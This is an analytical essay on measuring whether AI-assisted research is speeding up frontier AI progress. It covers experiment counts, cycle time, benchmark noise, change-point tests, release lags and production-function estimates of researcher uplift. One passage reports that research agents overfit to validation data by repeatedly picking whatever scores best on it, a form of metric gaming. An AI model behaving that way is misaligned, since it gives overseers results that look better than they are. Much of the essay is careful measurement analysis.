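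Outsiders can run the method on public scores, since Epoch AI publishes its code, but they cannot rerun Anthropic's internal tests or find mistakes in them. Anthropic found one such mistake in June, in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. It had been running the test on whatever type of processor was available, which affected the timings. Mythos Preview's published result was a 42-fold speed-up, but on the same fixed processor, it achieved 61-fold and Mythos 5 achieved 70-fold. Anyone who compared Mythos 5's result with the published figure would have calculated a 64% improvement over Mythos Preview, when the real difference was about 14%.

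## Experiments completed and time from idea to result

A developer has to train a new model before it can measure the model's loss or benchmark scores, but its researchers finish experiments every day. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time, usually per researcher. Cycle time is the time from proposing an idea to having a result that settles whether to keep it. Both are closer to results than counts of code or agents. But both depend on several decisions about what to count, and a company can make its research look much faster by changing one of those decisions.

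### What to count

To test a new optimizer fairly, a researcher might train twenty small models at different learning rates. That is one experiment if the developer counts research questions and twenty if it counts training runs. Agents are very good at launching such sweeps, so the number of runs will probably rise faster than the number of questions.

The start of an idea is also hard to date. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives an unusually detailed record. The company let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, spend two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. For three related ideas, it noted when the idea first appeared in a source the agent could see, when the agent began to treat it as something to act on, and when the first run started. After Codex first tried one of these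 ideas, it took about 74 hours to try another that was nearly the same. A developer that measures from the first run would miss that delay.

The count should include experiments in which the idea clearly failed, because they show the developer whether to keep it. Runs that crash or that someone stops early use time and chips without providing that information. If a developer leaves out the time it lost on such runs, its cycle time will look shorter than it is.

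Leaving unfinished ideas out of the average causes a less obvious error. Suppose half of all ideas take two days to settle and the other half take forty. The average for last year's ideas is 21 days. Of the ideas proposed this month, only the quick ones have been settled, so their average is two days, and research appears to be about ten times as fast even though nothing has changed. The developer can avoid this by comparing the share of ideas settled within ten days in each period, counting only ideas that are at least ten days old.

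### More work in progress

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, connects the two measures:

throughput = work in progress / cycle time

It holds for long-run averages if experiments start and finish at about the same rate and all three quantities cover the same experiments.

Suppose a team has twenty experiments in progress and each takes five days, with one day of coding and analysis and four days of running on the company's chips. The team finishes four a day, and the chips are full with sixteen experiments running at a time. Coding agents then let the team keep sixty experiments in progress. Sixteen are still running, four are with a researcher or agent, and the other forty are in a queue. Because the chips still complete only four a day, each experiment waits ten days for them and takes fifteen days in total.

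This team is worse off. It gets as many results as before but waits three times as long for each, so its researchers find it harder to use one result to choose the next experiment. Yet the company could truthfully announce that it has three times as many experiments under way.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. It also reports that more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. Both figures measure how much work is going on, so throughput could have risen a lot or hardly at all.

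### Where the days go

An employee quoted by Anthropic estimates that models now implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about ten times as fast as before. Here is what a tenfold speed-up of coding and analysis would do to an imaginary ten-day experiment:

| Stage | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 0.3 |
| Running | 5 | 5 |
| Analysing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Waiting | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 |

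The experiment finishes only about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the experiment would still take six days, or finish 1.67 times as fast.

Throughput could rise by much more than that, or not at all. Each experiment used to need four days of a researcher's work and now needs less than half a day, so a researcher with unlimited chips could run ten times as many at once, though each would still take 6.4 days. If the company's chips were already in constant use, the researcher could complete no more experiments of this size than before.

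The gain also depends on the size of the experiment. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, finds that coding time tends to make up most of the cost of small experiments, while compute and running time can limit large ones. An experiment with three days of coding, one of running and one of analysis would shrink from five days to 1.4, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Researchers may shift towards small experiments simply because AI has made them so much quicker.

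AI assistance can also change waiting times. OpenAI's researchers seem to wait less for technical help. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because people now produce so much more code. Agents also wait for people. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. In Prime Intellect's first run, Claude Code kept treating its work as finished and requesting directions, and it sat idle for about 22 hours.

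### What developers have published

Anthropic's best-known figure, the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, measures a step that comes before experiments. Its baseline is also inconsistent. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two comparisons should give different multiples. For example, if output in 2025 was twice the 2024 level, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The comparison with 2024 is easier to interpret because 2024 came before the climb.

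As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers code merged for production, so it probably leaves out many of the scripts researchers write for a single experiment. It also includes much work that has little to do with research. For example, in April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, though Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done. The fixes helped customers but did not necessarily make training more efficient.

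The evidence on turnaround time is mostly anecdotal. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. OpenAI says a high-speed mode of Codex has cut its investigations of technical incidents from hours to minutes. Companies choose such examples because they are impressive, so they are a poor guide to the average speedup.

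OpenAI comes closest to publishing throughput. Its number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute had also grown significantly. The average can also understate AI's effect. If agents let fifty managers run one experiment each, total throughput rises but the average may fall.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) listed experiments under "Outputs", alongside lines of code and the company's own version of the ECI. The label is generous, because although researchers produce experiments, an experiment is only a step towards a better model. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports other OpenAI figures from that month. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of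 checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Having an agent check a training run saves a researcher time, but the run doesn't finish any sooner unless the agent catches a fault early.

Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of Google's new code, but this figure doesn't cover experiments. They propose 14 metrics for AI companies to track, but none counts experiments or measures the time from idea to result. The closest are how researchers divide their time and how the company divides its compute. Leaving out experiment counts and times seems like an oversight, since large developers presumably already log when each training job starts and ends.

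### More experiments without more progress

Prime Intellect's agents completed about 10,000 runs, using roughly 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they relied on new human records to keep improving. When Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, the agents could not beat the baseline.

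Many of the runs were also less informative than they could have been. Codex sometimes spent hours on the same few settings, or stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which can make a good idea look bad. The agents did not always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, and Prime Intellect suspects that they gave up on some promising ideas too early. It describes its set-up as rough and the result as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Still, one could not have predicted from the number of runs how little the record would improve.

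As experiments become easier to run, researchers also have good reason to test weaker ideas. AI models may eventually improve the choice of ideas, but the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction and had models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

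Testing more ideas also produces more false successes. If 1% of useless ideas pass a test by luck, a team that tries 100 of them will get about one false success, and a team that tries 1,000 will get about ten. *AIRA₂* (2026), a paper from Meta about AI research agents, reports that letting agents use many chips in parallel raised the number of experiments in proportion to the number of chips. It also describes how agents can overfit to validation data when they keep choosing whatever scores best on it, so a longer search can make the final result worse.

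Even a real success may not matter for large models. Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it would count as a very successful experiment but perhaps not as an improvement to the recipe.

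Finally, an experiment's results only help research if someone uses them, but a result that nobody reads adds as much to throughput as one that changes the next model. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue.

### Adjusting for quality

A developer can weight experiments by compute, count only the results it adopts, or report the share it adopts. These adjustments can give very different answers. Suppose agents let a team run 200 extra small experiments a month. Small experiments use 10 chip-hours each and large ones use 1,000, and the extra ideas are worse than the ones the team already tested:

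| Monthly figure | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 90 | 290 | 3.2 |
| Large experiments | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| All experiments | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |
| Chip-hours | 10,900 | 12,900 | 1.2 |
| Changes adopted | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Share adopted | 5% | 2.3% | 0.5 |

Weighting experiments by compute stops large numbers of tiny tests from dominating the count. But a company that keeps all its chips busy will then record the same throughput however good its researchers are, and if they find a way to answer a question with a tenth of the compute, that will look like a decline. Reporting separate counts for small, medium and large experiments is probably better.

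The adoption figures are more informative. In this example the team is finding 40% more improvements, even though the share adopted has halved. Testing weaker ideas lowers the share but is sensible when tests need few resources, so the share should not be used alone. A developer could also raise both the number and the share adopted by lowering its standards, and one adopted change may save far more compute than another.

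That last problem is hard to solve by judging how original the ideas are. METR (2026) graded each record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, by how non-obvious its idea was. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate ideas together contributed about 21-fold, and deep ideas and breakthroughs only about 1.5-fold. One contributor made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. A developer that counted only its most original ideas would miss most of this kind of progress, so it is better to weight each adopted change by its measured compute multiplier.

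### Following one kind of experiment over time

A developer can track one fixed kind of experiment instead of adjusting for changes in the mix. For example, it might record the median time to decide whether to keep a change to the training data, always using the same model size and the same tests. If that time falls from ten days to five, a shift towards easier or smaller experiments cannot be the reason.

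Anthropic's small-model training test, mentioned earlier, does something similar for Claude itself. The average speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models matters more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

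The budget also has to stay fixed. In August 2026, Prime Intellect compared many models on the contest to reduce training steps. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days of agent time, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% in 3.0 days. After 24 hours each, Fable 5 had closed about 41% and Opus 4.8 about 16%.

Public contests are convenient for measuring research time, but their records leave out most of the work. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up over the first 82 records would have taken roughly 5,600 hours, or nearly 70 hours per record. A developer can log its own failures, which would let it track all the work behind each improvement.

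A fixed experiment can also stop being representative of researchers' work. The relevant ideas may be in the models' training data, and METR cautions that what works for a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. In July, METR (2026) thought it plausible that agents could solve many textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimized methods used at the frontier. A developer therefore needs to track several kinds of experiment, including some expensive ones.

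### Why these measures are worth having

A company may release only a few frontier models a year, but a team that completes four experiments a day gets about 120 results a month. If experiments finished independently, that count would vary randomly by about 9%, so a 50% rise would be clear within a month or two. The actual variation is larger because researchers launch experiments in batches and one technical failure can delay many of them.

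Internal records can also show a change within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A benchmark trend could not have shown this shift so quickly. The shift also makes OpenAI's record experiment count for August harder to interpret, because if the other models were smaller, researchers may have completed more experiments that month partly by running ones that needed less compute.

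## Noise, delay and how soon a change of pace can be seen

A benchmark trend, unlike a count of experiments, gains only a few new models a year. An analyst checks for a change of pace by fitting a line to the models' scores, but the slope can change for reasons unrelated to research.

### Where the noise comes from

Each score is an estimate. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Record scores were rising by about 14 points a year, so the interval covers more than five months of progress. Time horizon estimates are noisier. An Epoch AI dataset lists METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or about 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

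The problem gets worse as models approach the limit of a test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR could hardly estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artefact. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

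Uneven release dates can make a trend depend on a single model. Epoch AI fits one line to the ten record-setting models without reasoning, which gained about 6 points a year, and another to the thirteen with reasoning, which gained about 14. The first line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The next record came almost a year later, and eight more followed in the year after that. Without GPT-4, the first line rises by about 10.8 points a year, and the acceleration factor falls from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4 belongs in the fit because it held the record for most of a year, but moving its score from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval changes the factor from about 1.6 to 3.0.

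Several models can also come from one pretraining run. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart of Anthropic's scores have the same dates as public ones, and took each to share a pretrained model with its public counterpart. If so, each pair adds two points to the chart but not much more evidence than a single point would, because an unusually good pretraining run would raise both scores.

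Models of different sizes may follow different trends. In dprkay's versions of the chart, the largest models have recently improved by 27 to 29 points a year, but the line without the Mythos models rises by about 35 points a year. These trends can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Distillation from Mythos may have temporarily sped up the smaller models' improvement.

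Finally, analysts often keep only the models that set records, and some of those set records by luck. Suppose that equally good models get scores with random errors of about 2 points. The best of two will score about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 3.1 points too high. So if developers start releasing models more often, the record can rise by 2 points even if the models are no better. The record can also pass from one company to another. nostalgebraist argues that the field appeared to accelerate in 2024 because OpenAI sped up and then set most of the records.

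### How many models it takes

The standard error of a slope is its typical error due to chance. If scores scatter around the trend by σ points, and t is each model's release date in years, then

standard error = σ / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

We assume σ is 3 points, because measurement error alone gives almost 2 for recent models, and differences in size and timing could plausibly account for the rest. With five models spread evenly over a year, the squared distances from the average date add up to 0.625, so the standard error is 3/0.79, or about 3.8 points a year. If the same five models come out within six months, every distance halves and the standard error doubles to 7.6.

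Now suppose that a developer's pace rises from 14 to 28 points a year:

| Models on the new trend | Period | Standard error (points a year) | Rise of 14, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 months | 15.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6 months | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6 months | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 28 | 6 months | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 12 months | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. After a year, a doubling of the pace can be distinguished from no change, but the 95% range for the acceleration factor still runs from 1.5 to 2.5. After six months, the range is 0.9 to 3.1, and the analyst would miss a real doubling more than half the time. Waiting helps much more than collecting extra models, since it would take 28 models in six months to match the precision of five models over a year.

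These figures don't include any error in the estimate of the earlier pace. If that estimate came from eight models over 18 months, its standard error would be about 2.2, which would reduce the one-year result from 3.7 standard errors to 3.2 and the six-month result only slightly. Whether the analyst knows the scatter in advance matters more. If they have to estimate it from the same five models, the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to 3.2, which leaves the one-year result on the borderline.

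The scatter could also be smaller. Epoch AI's record-setting reasoning models typically lie only about 1.2 points from their trend line, and with that scatter six months would be enough to see a change of pace. But those models come from the whole field, and including only record-setters makes the series look smoother. A single developer that releases models of several sizes can't assume its scatter will be this small.

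### Choosing the break after seeing the data

The example also assumes that the analyst knows when the pace changed. Usually they don't, so they use a change-point test. They fit one straight line to all the data, then fit two lines that meet at a possible break date, and repeat this for every plausible date. The date that gives the smallest errors is the best estimate of the break. Two lines nearly always fit better than one, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than a search through all those dates would produce by chance.

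Climate researchers have already debated how to detect a change of pace. In *How not to detect warming acceleration*, Hausfather (2026) criticizes a paper for trying every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, picking the one with the greatest contrast, and then testing it as if it had been the only candidate. Hausfather applied the same procedure to 5,000 simulated temperature records with steady warming. It found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them, although the test should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

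The paper also fitted two separate lines that did not have to meet. The later line started below the end of the earlier one, so it was steeper, rising by 0.41°C per decade compared with 0.32°C for a continuous line that bends in the same year. Hausfather thinks warming probably has sped up. A stricter test, which treats the date of the change as unknown, gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value falls below 0.001 when the statistical model also includes El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. An AI developer could likewise reduce the noise in its measurements by including each model's size and training compute.

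Ho and colleagues tried to detect simulated accelerations in AI benchmark scores. Their method estimated when the trend changed and raised an alarm if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, much sooner than in the example above, partly because the rule was lenient. When the pace had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the conditions). If the pace really doubled in one period out of five and the method always detected it, only about 40% of alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, which seems right.

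Testing again after every release raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests on a growing series overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A developer can avoid some of these false alarms by choosing the date of the possible change in advance, such as when its researchers got a much better assistant. It still has to decide how long the effect should take to appear. After allowing for a jump with Mythos, dprkay found that Anthropic's slope rose 1.63-fold, or 1.69-fold if the new trend started ten weeks later.

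### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the change at April 8, 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, a factor of 1.85.

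Two standard criteria that penalize extra complexity favoured the break, by ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one about 90% of the time on the first criterion and 80% on the second. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few models. Resampling doesn't show how often a steady trend would pass the same test, which Hausfather's simulation measured. The 90% interval for the acceleration factor was 1.3 to 3.1, so the measured trend sped up, but perhaps by only 30%.

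The interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the usual explanation for the break, in September 2024, after the interval had ended. The method may have dated the break too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the lines can only reach the higher scores by bending before it. Alternatively, ordinary models may already have started improving faster, as their scores suggest when GPT-4 is excluded.

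The second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. To prevent a flexible curve from winning just by bending to fit every point, the researchers fitted each one to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, added another observation and repeated the process. They did this for four measures:

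| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Acceleration |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Acceleration |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
| An index based on WeirdML | No sign of acceleration |

Across the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. Reasoning brought a one-time jump, and progress after it was two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the study could not establish whether the pace had risen once or was still rising.

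The result for WeirdML could mean that progress sped up only on some tasks. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

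Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. It used record-setting models, the main numbered releases, the best score available each day, and straight lines drawn between records. The conclusions held in all four, which makes the 2024 acceleration fairly convincing. But the first study's data ended 20 months after the estimated break. Ho and colleagues' method, run on similar data, found a factor of 1.95, just under its detection threshold of 2.

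### From a better assistant to a released model

Even a measure with no noise would be late, because faster research has to go through several stages before it reaches a public model:

| Stage | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Researchers adopt a better assistant | 1–6 months |
| They test ideas with it and settle on a recipe | 1–4 months |
| The developer trains a model | 2–4 months |
| Its staff use the model before release | 1–3 months |
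| Outsiders score the released model | Up to 1 month |

Adoption can be slow when it requires people to work differently. Anthropic links the 2025 rise in its code output to Claude running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and the steeper rise in 2026 to models that could work independently for longer. Adoption can also be quick, at least among keen users. Spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks in summer 2026, according to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures.

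The time for testing ideas is mostly a guess. Single experiments often take days, but a developer needs many of them, some quite large, before it risks a major training run on a new recipe. DeepSeek-V3's training run took 55 days, which gives at least one firm figure for that stage. Reinforcement learning and safety tests come after that. For internal use, the August model that nearly matched Fable 5.2's pretraining loss came about three months before Fable 5.2's release. Scoring is often quick, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after release and that METR may skip some models.

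Together, the stages take about 5 to 18 months. An improvement in reinforcement learning can arrive sooner because the developer can apply it to an already pretrained model. dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements take three to six months longer to show up.

A public measure can look normal for months after research has sped up. Suppose a developer's researchers double their pace in January and the first model to benefit comes out in October. An outsider who looks at the trend in September will correctly find that released models are improving at the old rate. If the pace of research keeps rising, a late measure will always be too low. For example, if the pace doubles every year, a measure that is nine months late will show only about 60% of the current pace. Released models can also go on improving quickly for months after research has slowed.

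Something like this may have happened in 2026. As of September 1, no public model had beaten Fable 5's ECI score from June, and the record was almost 3 points below the trend for reasoning models, though still within normal variation. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two findings don't directly conflict, since one company can speed up while the field's record rises steadily. Internal models also affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, and that adding internal ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

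Anthropic has judged its pace of progress by more than its finished models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, though this was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models.

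### Comparing the measures

The times in the second column below start when researchers begin working faster, and the third column gives the extra time needed to distinguish a doubling from chance. All the times are rough.

| Measure | Delay before it can change | Extra time to confirm a doubling | Main sources of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments completed and cycle time | Days to weeks | 1–2 months | Changes in what counts as an experiment |
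| Compute multipliers from the developer's own runs | 1–4 months | 3–6 months | Errors in loss; poor tuning of the old recipe |
| Pretraining loss of large models | 3–8 months | About a year | Few training runs; changes in data or format |
| Benchmark scores of internal models | 3–8 months | 6–12 months | Score error; model size; choice of tests |
| Benchmark scores of public models | 4–12 months | 6–12 months | The same, plus release dates and selection of records |
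| Efficiency estimates from public data | 4–12 months | Years, if ever | Unknown training compute |

The measures that show a change soonest are also the easiest to misread. Cycle time, for example, is becoming harder to define. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

Compute multipliers look like the best compromise between noise and delay. A recipe that improves 1.3-fold in a quarter at the old pace would improve about 1.7-fold at twice the pace. If the developer can measure the multiplier to within 10%, it should be able to see a doubling of the pace after one or two quarters, before it releases any model trained with the new recipe.

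## Separating AI assistance from more compute and more staff

A developer whose models are improving faster has to work out how much of the speedup is due to AI assistance, because its compute and staff have usually grown too. Economists have the same difficulty explaining why a country's output has grown, and analysts of AI progress have borrowed two of their methods. Growth accounting divides growth among its sources, and a production function is an equation that relates output to inputs.

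### Dividing up the growth

On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute has two parts:

growth in log effective compute = growth in log training compute + growth in log efficiency

If training compute rises fourfold a year and efficiency rises sixfold, effective compute rises 24-fold. In natural logarithms, compute contributes 1.39 and efficiency 1.79 of the total 3.18. Better methods and data therefore account for about 56% of progress.

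If the overall rate doubles to 6.36 while training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, efficiency gains must account for the other 4.97, about 2.8 times as much as before. Converted from log units, efficiency has to rise 144-fold a year instead of sixfold.

That factor of 2.8 does not depend very heavily on the starting figures. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind efficiency estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. But efficiency growth would have to speed up by a factor of 3.3 if efficiency had been rising threefold a year, and by 2.6 if it had been rising tenfold. Changes in the growth of training compute matter about as much. If training compute stopped growing just as the overall rate doubled, efficiency would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before. If compute began to grow eightfold a year, 2.4 times as fast would be enough.

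In practice, the effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate completely. Some methods work better in larger training runs, so more compute also raises measured efficiency.

### From efficiency to research labour

The formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses for the pace of algorithmic progress is an example of a Cobb-Douglas production function. The general form is

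pace of efficiency gains = k × (research labour)^a × (experiment compute)^b

Here k is a constant, and the exponents a and b normally add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Both inputs were already growing before AI was much help, and that growth went into maintaining the old pace. In this calculation, "unchanged" therefore means an input stayed on its old trend, and "doubled" means it reached twice the level of that trend.

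With equal weights, a and b are both 0.5, so if experiment compute is unchanged, the rate of efficiency gains scales with the square root of labour. For those gains to come 2.8 times as fast (2.77 before rounding), labour has to rise by a factor of 2.77 squared, or about 7.7. If AI is the only reason that labour has increased, researcher uplift has to be 7.7 for overall progress to double.

The required uplift depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody has measured well. At the ends of Greenblatt's range, it would fall to 4.3 with a labour exponent of 0.7 and rise to 30 with one of 0.3. A company could roughly estimate its labour exponent from its own accounts. Under Cobb-Douglas, the labour exponent equals the share of the research budget spent on labour if the company divides that budget efficiently, so a company that spends more on experiment compute than on researchers probably has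 a labour exponent below 0.5.

### When compute is the bottleneck

Cobb-Douglas implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. That is hard to believe at the extreme, since a thousand brilliant researchers with one chip would mostly be waiting for it. A more general equation, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, lets the inputs replace each other less easily:

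pace = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas. At lower values, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can contribute. In the table, the weights stay equal and experiment compute continues on its old trend.

| Elasticity σ | Uplift needed for 2.8 times the efficiency gains | Fastest possible pace with unlimited labour |
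|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 7.7 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 11 | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 18 | 5 times |
| 0.6 | About 670 | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 2 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for an experiment that takes equal time to code and to run. Even instant coding would only halve the total time. At this elasticity, AI assistance alone cannot have doubled a developer's overall progress, so if progress did double, the developer's compute must also have changed.

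Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation but describes each input as only as useful as the other allows, which suggests poorer substitution. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI research, further gains in automated coding matter less and less because experiment compute limits the research.

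Besides coding, the model tracks research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, which can raise the limit. An AI system with better taste gets more out of each chip, which has the same effect in the equation as more experiment compute. With σ at 0.5, doubling the value of every experiment would raise the limit from 2 times the old pace to 4, and an uplift of 4.5 would then be enough for the 2.8-fold gain. One of the model's developers adds that a laboratory with plentiful AI labour could move towards research that needs fewer chips.

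There is little direct evidence on how much compute limits research progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This could be because labour substitutes well for compute, or because Anthropic expects to have enough chips. In the second case, the finding is little help in predicting what would happen if chips were scarce.

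### More staff and harder ideas

Hiring also increases research labour, but by less than the increase in headcount. Greenblatt distinguishes a serial speed-up, in which everyone works faster, from a parallel one, in which the company has more people of the same quality. The parallel kind is worth much less, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

Suppose headcount is twice what its old trend predicts. If this counted as twice the labour, the uplift required from AI would fall from 7.7 to 3.8. If doubling headcount only helps as much as making everyone 1.4 times as fast, the required uplift falls to 5.4. By the same rule, a company would need about 59 times the staff to match an uplift of 7.7 through hiring alone. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Extra staff therefore probably don't explain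 all of a large acceleration, though they could easily explain part of it.

The calculation so far covers only the moment when progress speeds up. As the easy ideas run out, the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. How quickly it has to rise depends on how fast inputs had to grow to maintain the old pace.

Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year. With equal weights on compute and labour, that alone raises total research input about 1.7-fold a year. Suppose the old pace of progress needed exactly this much growth to make up for harder ideas. At 2.8 times that pace, ideas get harder 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and research input must grow about 4.6-fold a year. If compute continues to triple, labour must grow sevenfold a year. The required uplift starts at 7.7 and reaches about 12 after three months, 20 after six and 54 after a year.

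If staff had also been doubling every year, the uplift would have to grow even faster, about 24-fold a year. Sustaining the old pace would have taken more growth in inputs, which would mean ideas had been getting harder to find more quickly.

Either the uplift from AI is growing extraordinarily fast, or a doubling caused by AI alone will be short-lived, or this simple model overstates how quickly ideas get harder to find. The last is quite possible, because a breakthrough can open up a new set of easy ideas, as reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have done. But an analyst who attributes a year of doubled progress to a constant uplift ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find.

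### From code to uplift, and from progress to uplift

Kwa and Cotra both try to infer the uplift at Anthropic, starting from opposite ends of the chain. Kwa starts with the eightfold rise in merged code. If researchers spent a fraction β of their time coding before AI, and coding and other work combine as in Cobb-Douglas, then

uplift = (increase in code)^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people asked about it, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83.

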